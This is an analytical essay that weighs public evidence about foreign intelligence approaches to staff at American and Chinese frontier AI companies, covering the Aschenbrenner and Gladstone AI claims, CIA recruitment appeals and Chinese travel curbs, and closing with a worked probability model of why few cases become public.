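Former insiders and policy advocates have made some of the broadest claims about spying on AI companies. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a small firm that advises the US government, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier AI company. A year earlier Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that these companies were practically giving their secrets away. Both had fairly good evidence that security was weak. But their discussions of threats to staff include no specific case of a foreign intelligence service approaching a frontier AI employee.

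### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. That year, in an internal memo, he called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key training methods. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the colleagues and leaders who first read the memo mostly found it helpful. A few weeks after he wrote it, OpenAI had what he called a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, human resources then gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

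OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail, and that colleagues shared such ideas all the time. He also said OpenAI had told him that his security memo to the board was why he was fired rather than warned. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, refers only to the memo.

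OpenAI disputes this. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company appreciated his concerns, that they "did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute over Aschenbrenner's dismissal without the internal records. The dispute matters little to the question of spying, because both sides agree that he raised security concerns. The memo is not public. Aschenbrenner says it was about how easily someone could steal from OpenAI, and he has not said that it reported a suspicious contact with an employee. The security overhaul at OpenAI that the Financial Times reported in 2025 is consistent with his criticism, although the company had other reasons for it.

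### What the essay adds

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays with a chapter on security called *Lock Down the Labs*. He predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but a successful theft might leave no public trace, so it is hard to tell whether he was right.

Some of the chapter's evidence for weak security is specific. Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels from zero to four and, as he read it, placed itself at zero. He noted that Linwei Ding had used a simple method to get files out of Google, which probably had the best security of any AI company. He also wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and that some of them talked at parties. His own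 experience supports this for OpenAI, but he had not worked at its rivals.

He offers much less on approaches to staff. His list of things that states can do includes "planting spies or seducing, cajoling, or threatening employees", and he adds that this happens on a large scale but is less public. He gives no example from an AI company. In the interview with Patel, he said that China threatens people's families and told a story from a memoir by a defector from Soviet military intelligence. The memoir may be a good guide to how Soviet officers recruited scientists, but it is not evidence about OpenAI.

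One footnote does describe contact with frontier AI staff. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had e-mailed "basically every person" named on Google's paper about its Gemini models. The e-mails supposedly offered very senior jobs that reported to ByteDance's chief technology officer in America. This is hearsay, but it is unusually easy to check, because any of the paper's hundreds of authors could look for the e-mail. If the story is right, it passes the first and third tests but falls short on the second, because a company that e-mails job offers to hundreds of people in its own name is behaving like an ordinary recruiter.

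Most criticism of Aschenbrenner's essay has been about topics other than OpenAI's security. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, objected that the essay's story of national rivalry makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned its assumptions about how soon AI would match human workers. Both critics could be right even if OpenAI's security was as bad as Aschenbrenner said.

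### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

The public learned about the intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum because two people who knew about it spoke anonymously to the New York Times. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the Times report, the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from staff discussions but did not get into the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees at a company meeting in April 2023, but not the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

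The executives reportedly did not treat the intrusion as a national security matter because they believed the hacker was a private individual. The Times does not quote OpenAI on this, so the account seems to rest on the same two sources. The reliability of the executives' conclusion also depends on how well OpenAI looked for links to a foreign state. OpenAI had the records of the intrusion and may have searched thoroughly, but there was no police investigation, so nobody independent checked its conclusion.

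This was hacking, not an intelligence approach, whoever was responsible. It still became part of the discussion about China, partly because some employees feared a foreign state could do the same. The Star's headline says "others" could steal OpenAI's secrets, while the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) names China. Someone who saw only the second headline might assume China was a suspect.

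The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had alluded to this intrusion in his podcast interview, but the dates are hard to reconcile. He told Patel that OpenAI dismissed him just before his "cliff", the date when an employee's first shares vest, usually after a year. That would mean he joined around spring 2023, after the intrusion, yet he said the incident came a few weeks after his memo. He may have started earlier or meant a second incident. A note on the transcript withdraws an earlier link to the wrong incident but doesn't identify the right one.

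### Gladstone AI's interviews

Gladstone AI's claims come mostly from interviews. The State Department commissioned its first major report in November 2022, when Gladstone was a four-person firm set up to write such reports and brief officials, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. For *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), it spoke to more than 200 people. They included researchers and executives at frontier companies, cybersecurity experts and national security officials from several countries, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines to avoid catastrophic AI risks*. According to a notice on the report's title page, the views are the authors' and not the government's.

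Two of the authors, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, went further in June 2024. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that what American companies were developing was "just being stolen on a routine basis". The brothers would not say which company had which problem, to protect their sources. This is sensible, since a company that recognised a particular flaw might work out which of its few dozen specialists had talked about it, but it also means that companies have no specific charge to answer. Google DeepMind replied only that it took security seriously, and the State Department called Gladstone's work "just one of many sources".

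Some of the examples had passed through several people. In one, a security official at an AI company told a colleague that Chinese theft was not a concern because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. An insider passed this on to Edouard Harris, who told the newspaper. The Harrises found the official's reasoning naive, since a thief might not show off what it had stolen. They have a point, but the story also shows that insiders disagree, since this official had apparently seen no sign of the thefts that other insiders called routine.

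For their next report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. Many, such as constitutional lawyers, export-control experts and executives of data-centre construction firms, could not be expected to know about approaches to AI staff. The brothers did not try to find a representative group. They describe a "network of insiders" at AI companies and security agencies, built over four years, and call the Silicon Valley gossip mill "surprisingly reliable". People who are worried about security and want the government to act have the most reason to join such a network. During one company tour, a researcher took Jeremie Harris aside and urged him to recommend nationalising frontier AI research.

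Their best evidence, a specific account from a former OpenAI researcher, is again about weak security. He told them about two flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable model weights and copy them undetected. He said staff had reported both, but months passed without a fix. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that an OpenAI spokesperson told TIME it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated". In that reply, the spokesperson didn't deny that the flaws once existed.

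The section on personnel is more general. Harris and Harris write that China's Ministry of State Security pressures people of Chinese origin through their relatives, money and other ties to China. Unnamed intelligence professionals described how the pressure escalates. A relative may first lose access to healthcare or a career opportunity, and later the state may seize property or imprison someone. If this is right, it could happen to an AI researcher with parents in China, but the section gives no example of an AI researcher who was pressured this way.

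Its most vivid story comes from a former national security executive, who said that Chinese students at Berkeley panicked during a power cut because they had to check in with someone at set times and feared that their families would suffer if they missed a check-in. The executive seems to have heard this from counterintelligence staff, who had heard it from a dormitory assistant. None of these sources is identified, and the story is about university students, not frontier AI staff.

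A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that a "pretty high portion" of staff at frontier companies are Chinese nationals. This is evidence about how many people China might be able to pressure, but it doesn't show how many have been pressured. Treating it as if it did would put a large group of employees under suspicion without evidence against any of them, a mistake with a long history in American trade-secret cases.

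The published report has many blacked-out passages, which may contain better evidence. The Harrises told TIME that the full version had circulated in the White House.

### Where the claim of penetration comes from

"Penetrated" can mean that a state has hacked a company's computers, bugged its offices or recruited its staff. Only recruitment requires an intelligence approach, and people who use the word often do not say which they mean. The table lists the earliest source given for each of the main claims.

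| Claim | Earliest source given | What supports it | Does it describe contact with AI staff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has "fully penetrated" American AI companies | Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, in a passage Aschenbrenner reproduced | Andreessen called it "my own assumption" | No; he suggested that a spy could bribe cleaners |
| China has "almost certainly" penetrated all of them | An unnamed former defence official, in Harris and Harris | His professional assessment | Not specified |
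| States regularly steal leading model weights | Unnamed company insiders, in Harris and Harris | No published explanation of how they knew | No |
| China has obtained unpublished Google research and shared it with its students | An unnamed former senior intelligence official, in Harris and Harris | Cases that are not public | Not specified |
| ByteDance e-mailed nearly all the authors of the Gemini paper | Friends of Aschenbrenner | Hearsay | Yes, but as open recruiting by a company |

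The most famous of these claims, the one about every frontier company, thus rests on one official's judgement. He had experience in counterintelligence, so his opinion is worth more than Andreessen's assumption, but as far as the report shows, he did not work at the companies. Harris and Harris also quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought the company's leaders knew that China had "probably" penetrated it. They include his caveat, which he stressed, that this was a guess and that he had no direct knowledge of the leaders' thinking. In another footnote, they admit having no specific information on which Chinese companies received the stolen secrets.

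Harris and Harris argue that later events justified the insiders' concerns, citing the e-mail campaign against OpenAI's staff and the Ding case. They call the hackers behind the e-mails "Diplomatic Specter", but OpenAI called the group SweetSpecter. Both cases confirm that people in or near China wanted these companies' secrets. However, OpenAI described the e-mails as a failed attempt, and Ding's files did not include model weights, so neither case supports the claim that states regularly steal model weights.

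Retellings have made the claims look more official and more independent of each other than they are. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China* called the 2025 report "government-sponsored". Its source, TIME, had written only that Gladstone consults for the government; the State Department had commissioned the earlier report. The LessWrong forum post *Implications of the AI Security Gap* cites Aschenbrenner for the view that AI companies are far from secure against states. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* reached a similar conclusion about data centres. Such work can strengthen the case that the companies are vulnerable, but it provides no evidence on whether anyone has contacted their employees.

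### What anonymous interviews can show

AI employees have good reasons not to give their names. Aschenbrenner says he received a warning just for sending a memo to his own company's board. He also says he gave up nearly $1 million in OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement restricting what he could say. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that companies were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. If reporters and investigators accepted only named sources, they would miss much of what companies prefer to keep quiet, including the 2023 intrusion.

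That report worked well because the two sources described an event. They gave a month, a place and a meeting where hundreds of employees could have heard the same thing, so a false account would have been easy to expose. Much of what Gladstone's sources provided was opinion about how bad things were, which is much harder to check, even for someone inside the company.

Readers also cannot tell how many witnesses there are. Harris and Harris quote a former executive of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology firms. He said that if lawmakers knew how compromised one company "might be", many would want to "shut this all down". Later in the report, the former defence official who said every company was penetrated says that lawmakers who understood the problem would push for tighter controls. These could be two people who reached the same conclusion independently,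 two colleagues who had discussed it, or one person described in two ways.

The totals of 100 and 200 interviews do not show how many interviewees worked at a frontier company, how many of those had received a suspicious approach themselves, or how many had only heard of one. Readers would need these numbers to weigh the evidence, and Gladstone could publish them without naming a person or a company.

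*How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) shows how a reporter can label anonymous claims more clearly. Several researchers told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had told the head of another AI company at a holiday party how many chips OpenAI had. Goldman specifies that two people said they had overheard this themselves and that spokespeople for both men denied it, though the reader still cannot tell who is right.

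Anonymous government sources raise the same difficulty. Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, complained that a Reuters story about radios hidden in Chinese electrical equipment was "short on fact and long on innuendo". He asked for more details and credible named sources. Details are often more useful than names, because a named former official who offers only an impression can be held responsible for it, but readers still have nothing to check.

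### What the speakers gain

Nearly everyone who speaks publicly about spying on AI companies could benefit from being believed. Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund at about the same time as he published his essay, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, much of it bet on the AI boom that the essay predicted. The claims about spies help the fund only indirectly, by making AI look like a national priority. Some former colleagues suspected that he had planned all this while still at OpenAI. But he received a warning over the memo and may have lost his job because of it, so it is better evidence of what he believed than the essay is.

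Gladstone's business is to warn and advise governments, so it gains influence when a threat looks urgent. It offers further briefings several times in its 2025 report. Andreessen has long supported open-source AI, and keeping models secret seems pointless if China already has everything.

Security vendors have a more direct interest. Strider sells companies information about threats from foreign states. According to Constantin, its chief executive, Greg Levesque, told the Financial Times that big technology companies were now targets "in the same way" as countries. Levesque also presented a report with the head of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological competitiveness. According to an account from George Washington University, the report found a "massive uptick" in the Chinese government's recruitment of AI scientists in the United States.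 If "recruitment" includes openly advertised jobs and grants, as it often does in such reports, the increase may have little to do with spies. James Mulvenon, the consultant who described suspicious LinkedIn requests, has a similar commercial interest.

John Carlin, a law-firm partner and former Justice Department official who has advised companies on these risks, said in Axios (2024) that, in his experience, some smaller clients "just haven't thought about it at all". Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that he suspected AI would go through what the chip industry had suffered. A year later, TIME quoted Allen as an outside expert on Gladstone's findings. He reasoned that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable. His argument about ability is sound, but both articles report the same expert's opinion.

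A foreign threat helps AI companies ask for export controls or government protection, but a reputation for poor security could put off customers. OpenAI's reply that Gladstone's claims looked outdated served its interest in appearing secure.

Three advocates rely on one official's comparison of China's hacking programme with those of other nations, which does not cover intelligence officers who cultivate employees. In January 2024 Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, said that China's programme was bigger than those of all other major nations combined, and that its hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least fifty to one. Officials compete for budgets, and the ratio was an obvious argument for more staff. Lin (2026) repeated both statements in testimony to a commission that advises Congress, adding that the exact ratio mattered less than China's ability to run many operations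 at once. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone also used the comparison with other nations.

Having an interest in a claim doesn't make it false. If a vendor would have warned of spies either way, the warning is very weak evidence of spies, but it isn't evidence that there are none. People who know the subject usually work in it, so ignoring everyone with an interest would mean ignoring most of the people with experience. People also sometimes acquire the interest after forming the belief. Aschenbrenner has put almost all his wealth into his fund, according to its spokesperson, which suggests that he believes his forecasts.

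Interested parties are sometimes proved right. The FBI had budgets to defend when it accused Xu Yanjun of trying to obtain secrets from an aircraft-engine engineer, but a jury convicted him based on messages and witnesses. The strength of such evidence does not depend on the motives of whoever presents it. If a Gemini author published ByteDance's e-mail with its technical records, it would be equally good evidence whether the author was a critic of China or wanted the job.

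## What is known about approaches to AI staff in China?

China also has frontier AI companies, including DeepSeek and the e-commerce group Alibaba, so American and allied intelligence services have much the same reasons to want access to their staff. The CIA has openly advertised for Chinese technology workers to get in touch, and Chinese authorities have reportedly kept some AI researchers from travelling as a precaution. Neither shows that an intelligence officer has ever contacted an engineer at one of these companies.

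### What the CIA says it wants

American officials have been fairly open about their interest in Chinese AI. In Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency's top priority was China, and in particular helping US companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in areas such as AI and chips.

Ellis discussed the subject again at a cybersecurity conference in Washington on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, he said that competing with China required different intelligence targets because much of the relevant information is in the private sector.

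Chinese media gave a stronger version of these remarks. China Military's *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a commentary first published by the state-run Global Times, reported that Ellis regarded information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology as possible intelligence for the CIA. 凤凰网's *三问美国情报头子* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix, claimed that he had called these fields "legitimate targets" for infiltration and theft. The summary of CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reported only that he had implied that US agencies were spying on Beijing.

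The Global Times version is a reasonable reading, since a private sector that matters in the technology race must include companies like DeepSeek. But it covers only what the CIA wants to know, and the agency could learn that by hacking instead of approaching staff. Ellis also told Axios that Cold War human intelligence methods were getting much harder to use successfully, partly because of adversaries' surveillance technology.

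The Pentagon may be planning something closer to the fake consultancies that the FBI blames on China. *Pentagon looks to build a deep-cover spy program to confront China* (2026), a Washington Post story that ChinaTechNews republished, describes a proposed programme in which American operatives would pose as businesspeople with no visible link to the government. Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the programme told the newspaper that it was part of a wider campaign of economic warfare against China and other competitors. They said it was still being planned in October 2026, so it cannot explain any earlier approach to AI staff.

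### The recruitment videos

The CIA began its public appeal to people in China on 2 October 2024 with a text-only video in Mandarin that explained how to contact the agency through its public website and its dark web site. In its announcement, the CIA (2024) addressed people in authoritarian countries generally and did not mention any profession. It published the same instructions in Korean and Farsi, after what it called a successful effort in Russia.

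Two short films followed in May 2025, one about a senior Communist Party official and the other about a junior government worker with access to classified information. Both characters lose faith in the system and contact the CIA. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported more than five million views on the first day. This figure is weak evidence of how many officials saw the films, because China blocks YouTube and X, and anyone elsewhere could watch them.

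Neither film is about an engineer, but Martina's *New CIA videos aim to lure Chinese officials* quotes an unnamed CIA official as saying the agency was also seeking information on advanced science and on military and cyber technology.

By 2026 the CIA was asking for technology workers more directly. IBTimes UK's *Did The CIA Just Launch Mandarin Recruitment Drive On X?* reports that a January appeal sought people in the defence, national security and advanced technology sectors, and people who knew about economic policy. A film released in February has a mid-level army officer as its main character, but the accompanying text was aimed at a much wider audience. Energy Daily's *Beijing vows 'measures' after CIA Chinese-language recruitment ad* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says the text asked whether readers worked in "science, or advanced technology fields", or dealt with people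 who did.

That audience clearly includes DeepSeek engineers and their friends and relatives. The text is therefore direct evidence that the CIA wants to recruit from a group that includes frontier AI staff. It is better evidence of intent than anything comparable about Chinese services, whose intentions outsiders usually have to infer from fake websites and e-mails. The CIA also published the text under its own name, so there is no doubt about its source.

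The CIA video is an appeal to millions of people, and its existence does not show that anyone answered it. An engineer who sees it and does not respond has not received an intelligence approach. An approach would begin if the engineer wrote to the CIA and an officer replied. Similarly, the fake job advertisements in the Five Eyes bulletin lead to an approach only after somebody applies.

The CIA has claimed some success without giving figures. In CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, an unnamed official said that earlier videos had "inspired new sources" and that more and more people with knowledge of China were volunteering. The official also said the agency would not keep releasing videos if they didn't work. This is a weak argument, because the videos are cheap and might be worth making even if they only made the Chinese authorities distrust their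 own officials. The claim may still be true, but it isn't evidence that any of the volunteers work on AI.

### The Ministry of State Security's warnings

China's Ministry of State Security looks for foreign spies in China and runs its own spies abroad. Since it opened a public account on the messaging service WeChat in 2023, it has published many warnings, some of which describe cases.

One of the first cases, in August 2023, concerned a man surnamed Zeng, who worked for a military-industrial group and had gone to Italy to study. The ministry said that a CIA officer at the US embassy in Rome befriended him over meals and outings, then offered him money and help moving his family to America in return for information about the Chinese military. Later that month the ministry said the CIA had recruited an official surnamed Hao through a contact at the US embassy in Japan. In January 2024 it accused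 Britain's MI6 of using the head of a foreign consultancy, surnamed Huang, to gather secrets in China and look for recruits.

If the ministry's accounts are right, all three cases pass the first two tests, and Zeng's is a textbook example of cultivation. But none of the three people worked at an AI company, and an outsider can't find a court file from just a surname and a rough job description. The ministry also investigates espionage itself, so its account of each case is the prosecution's account.

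The ministry has also warned people closer to AI research. In September 2024 it told students with access to sensitive research that foreign spies might pose as scholars or consultants, offer well-paid part-time work, or use attractive men and women to draw them into relationships. American officials warn about the same fake recruiters and honeypots. The similarity could mean that services on both sides use the same methods, but either government could also have based its warning on general knowledge of espionage.

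In March 2025 the ministry announced a death sentence for a man surnamed Liu, a former assistant engineer at a research institute. The ministry said he had copied secret files before resigning and then offered them to a foreign intelligence service. This looks more like insider theft than an intelligence approach, because Liu contacted the service first.

The Global Times commentary repeats the ministry's much broader claim that the CIA's networks in China have suffered a "fatal blow" in recent years. There is independent support for an earlier blow, long before DeepSeek existed. In 2017 the New York Times reported, citing current and former American officials, that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Neither the ministry's claim nor the CIA's statements about new volunteers are detailed enough to show how many sources the agency has now.

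### Passports and travel limits

Zeng and Hao were both abroad when the alleged recruitment began. Such cases can give a government reason to keep its most valuable researchers at home, and several reports since 2025 suggest that China has been doing so.

On 28 February 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to Timsina (2025), *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the newspaper described fears that travellers might divulge confidential information about China's progress and that the United States might detain executives as bargaining chips. In 2018 Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. GZERO Media (2025)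 reports that the warnings came from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai and were not a formal ban.

Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* also says in its headline that those who travelled had to report their contacts in detail when they returned. If this is right, Chinese officials may hold records somewhat like the suspicious contact reports that American defence contractors file, but outsiders cannot see them.

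In March 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek had taken the passports of some key employees to prevent leaks of trade secrets or even state secrets. The report relied on three anonymous sources, according to *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*, a copy of a Verge post on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The Decoder, another technology site, noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company's managers or the government had ordered the restrictions, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees they affected.

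In May 2026 Bloomberg, again citing people familiar with the matter, reported that similar controls had spread to other private AI companies. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* summarises the report and dates the start of DeepSeek's controls to "earlier this year", although other outlets had described them more than a year before. Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, gives further details that it attributes to the same reporting. It says that researchers the state considers strategically important, including some at Alibaba, needed approval before going abroad, and that officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had told headhunters to stop recruiting from the company.

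The newest restrictions are public law, so the evidence for them does not depend on unnamed sources. China introduced new exit-and-entry rules on 15 September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) describes them as barring citizens "deemed a potential threat to national technology security" from leaving. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a republished Globe and Mail story, quotes narrower wording from the state-run China Daily, covering people suspected of breaking export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) also refers to illegal activities. An AI engineer who had broken no rule would, at least on paper, be much safer under the narrower wording.

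These reports are good evidence that the Chinese authorities worry about losing what AI researchers know. But like the American companies' precautions, travel limits are only weak evidence of actual approaches, because they also guard against arrest abroad, as in Meng's case, and against ordinary hiring. The Globe and Mail story attributes the limits on senior AI engineers to fear that Western companies will poach top talent. The reported instruction to headhunters also suggests concern about ordinary hiring, though it would hinder a fake recruiter too.

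Exit limits can also serve as leverage in a business dispute. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Singapore-based AI company that had moved from China, Chinese authorities barred two of its co-founders from leaving the country while regulators investigated the deal. The dispute can be explained without espionage.

The travel limits might make some researchers easier to recruit. Intelligence services look for people with grievances, and having to hand over a passport gives an engineer a grievance. The characters in the CIA's films have grievances too, although they resent corrupt superiors rather than travel rules.

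### Two uneven records

Outsiders can check much less about an alleged approach in China than about one in the United States. In Ding's case, anyone could read the indictment, and a judge publicly rejected part of the prosecutors' argument. Chinese law closes trials that involve state secrets, so the public would probably not hear about it if a Chinese court had similar doubts about a spying charge.

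State control of the press makes this worse, because a Chinese newspaper that doubted one of the ministry's cases could hardly publish an investigation of it. The Phoenix commentary asserts that American theft of Chinese secrets is routine and large-scale, but gives no example.

Much of what is known about how Chinese AI staff are treated therefore comes from American news organisations citing unnamed sources. Those sources have even stronger reasons to stay anonymous than the Google engineer who described the woman at the gym. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security, so an engineer who talks to a foreign reporter about passports might be accused of a crime.

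The American press is also unlikely to reveal much about CIA approaches. A reporter would probably learn of a successful approach to a DeepSeek engineer from an official who broke the law by revealing it, and might hold the story back because publishing it could get the engineer killed. The lack of such stories is therefore weaker evidence that no approaches occurred than the lack of similar stories about OpenAI or Anthropic, whose employees can speak to journalists, hire lawyers and testify to Congress.

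An approach that the engineer refused and reported would be the most likely to become public, because the ministry could use it as a warning and would gain from embarrassing the CIA. A convincing warning would have to identify the engineer's employer and include evidence that outsiders could examine, such as the officer's messages.

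## Why can nobody say how common these approaches are?

An intelligence approach to an AI employee becomes a published case only if someone notices and reports it, an investigator links it to a foreign service, and someone who knows of the link makes it public. Approaches drop out at every step, and outsiders don't know how many. A few published cases could therefore come from dozens of approaches a year or from thousands.

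The chain can be written as a formula:

Published cases = approaches × P(noticed) × P(reported) × P(attributed) × P(made public) + false alarms

P stands for probability, and each probability applies only to the approaches that passed the previous step. For example, P(reported) is the share of noticed approaches that someone reports to a security team or an agency. False alarms are published cases with no intelligence service behind them.

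The formula is a simplification. An agency may learn of an approach by watching the other side, even if the target suspects nothing. US officials reportedly found out how close Alice Huang was to Nvidia's chief executive because they were already investigating chip smuggling. An engineer can also go to a reporter instead of the security team. But most approaches would have to get through all four steps to become public.

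### Where approaches drop out

A skilful approach is hard to notice because it looks like networking. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that an approach to an executive rarely begins with a request for secrets. Ma reports that it may start at a conference, over drinks, through a business introduction or on a dating app. O'Neill's warning signs include persistently asking about sensitive business and asking to meet influential colleagues, but a salesperson or an ambitious job-seeker might do both.

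According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which summarised a TechCrunch article in November 2026, agents often pose as investors, large customers, headhunters or industry advisers and build trust through business. Analysts reportedly think this works better than seduction because it is less likely to put the target on guard. If so, an employee trained mostly to spot seduction might miss it.

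Preparation for an approach is even less visible. *Generation of Automatic and Realistic Artificial Profiles* (2018), a paper on decoy accounts, describes how attackers can use professional networking sites to choose which employees to exploit. This is extremely hard to detect, according to the paper, because it happens outside the organisation.

An employee who does notice something odd may still keep quiet. The encounter may be embarrassing, especially for someone who is married, or the employee may already have said too much. People also fear for their jobs, and engineers on work visas may have to leave the country if they lose theirs. Employees of Chinese or Iranian origin may fear that reporting the contact will make them suspects.

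Such fears are spread unevenly among scientists in the United States. According to *Survey finds chilling effect of China* (2021), 50.7% of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with 11.7% of the others. These scientists were not AI company staff, and a person who fears surveillance may still report a strange message. But the gap is so large that reporting rates could easily differ between groups of AI company employees.

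Attribution is difficult because a company usually sees only its own side of an exchange. The best evidence of who made the approach, such as payment records and intercepted messages, is mostly held by agencies. There is a rough figure for defence contractors. IANS reports that in the 2025 financial year the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency received more than 22,000 suspicious contact reports and identified about 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology, or about one for every eight reports. A "foreign entity" can be an ordinary company, so the agency could presumably link only some of these incidents to an intelligence service.

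Finally, companies fear for their reputations and agencies protect their sources, so even a firm attribution may stay secret. An official quoted by Air University said the FBI opens an espionage case every 12 hours on average, which would be about 730 a year. The public never hears of many of these cases, though they cover every sector and some presumably turn out to involve no spy.

### An invented example

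The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people notice 20% of approaches and report 30% of those, investigators attribute 10% of the reported approaches to a foreign service, and 10% of the attributed ones become public. Then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0006, so six in every 10,000 approaches become public.

With 500 approaches a year, the expected number of published cases is 0.3 a year, or about three in ten years. If cases become public independently of one another, the chance of a year with none is e to the power of minus the expected number, where e is about 2.718. The table gives the results for three rates of approach, first with the original product and then with one ten times smaller.

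| Approaches in a year | Expected published cases if the product is 0.0006 | Chance of seeing none | Expected published cases if the product is 0.00006 | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 97% | 0.003 | 99.7% |
| 500 | 0.3 | 74% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.3 | 74% |

If the product is 0.0006, a year without a published case would be surprising with 5,000 approaches, but not with 50 or 500. The product could easily be ten times smaller, for instance if only 1% of attributed cases became public instead of 10%. Then even 5,000 approaches a year would produce no published case in about three years out of four, so a year without one is consistent with almost any rate.

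Waiting longer helps only if the product is roughly known. With 5,000 approaches a year and a product of 0.0006, the chance of three years in a row without a public case is about 1 in 8,000. With the smaller product, it is 41%.

False alarms also make it harder to estimate how common approaches are from published cases, because how far a reader should trust a case depends partly on how common approaches are. Suppose newspapers publish an average of one mistaken case every two years, or 0.5 a year. With 500 approaches a year and a product of 0.0006, they would also publish 0.3 genuine cases a year, so most published cases would be wrong. With 5,000 approaches a year, they would publish three genuine cases a year, and six out of seven published cases would be right.

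### Silence as safety, silence as skill

A lack of published cases is reassuring about the safety of AI staff only to the extent that approaches would otherwise have become public. Suppose a reader at first thinks that 50, 500 and 5,000 approaches a year are equally likely. After a year with no published cases, and with a product of 0.0006, the reader should put the chances at about 55%, 42% and 3%. With the smaller product, the chances are about 37%, 36% and 27%, close to the even split the reader started with.

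The lack of published cases does not prove that spies are skilled at hiding their approaches, because there would also be no cases if nobody were making any. A published case and the lack of one also can't both be evidence that approaches are frequent. If a published case would make frequent approaches more likely, the lack of one must make them less likely, even if only slightly.

A single published story can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the reader counts the Google engineer's encounter at the gym as one genuine published case in 2026. With a product of 0.0006, the chances of exactly one published case in a year are about 3%, 22% and 15% for the three rates. If the reader again began with an even split, the probability of 5,000 approaches a year would now be about 37%, compared with 3% after a year with no published cases. An estimate is of little use if it moves this much because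 of one anonymous account whose attribution outsiders cannot check.

People also generalise from a single arrest. *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (Sexton, 2026) appeared six days after the arrest of the OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan, and its summary called him a spy. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said in a court filing, cited by IANS, that prosecutors had acknowledged finding no new evidence that he acted as a foreign agent. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files found on his computer. Even a conviction for spying would be one case among an unknown number of employees, so it could not show how many foreign workers at these firms are spies.

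### The chance that one odd message comes from a state

An engineer who gets a strange message from a recruiter needs a different base rate, the share of such messages that come from a state. Nobody has published that rate either, so the numbers below are also invented.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 recruiter messages to AI staff is state-run, and that a warning sign, such as pressure to keep the conversation secret, appears in 60% of the state-run messages and 3% of the others. Out of 100,000 messages, 100 would be state-run, and 60 of those would show the sign. Of the 99,900 other messages, 2,997 would also show it. Only 60 of the 3,057 messages with the sign, about 2%, would therefore come from a state.

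Although the sign is 20 times as common in state-run messages, it produces far more false alarms than true ones because ordinary messages outnumber state-run ones by 999 to one.

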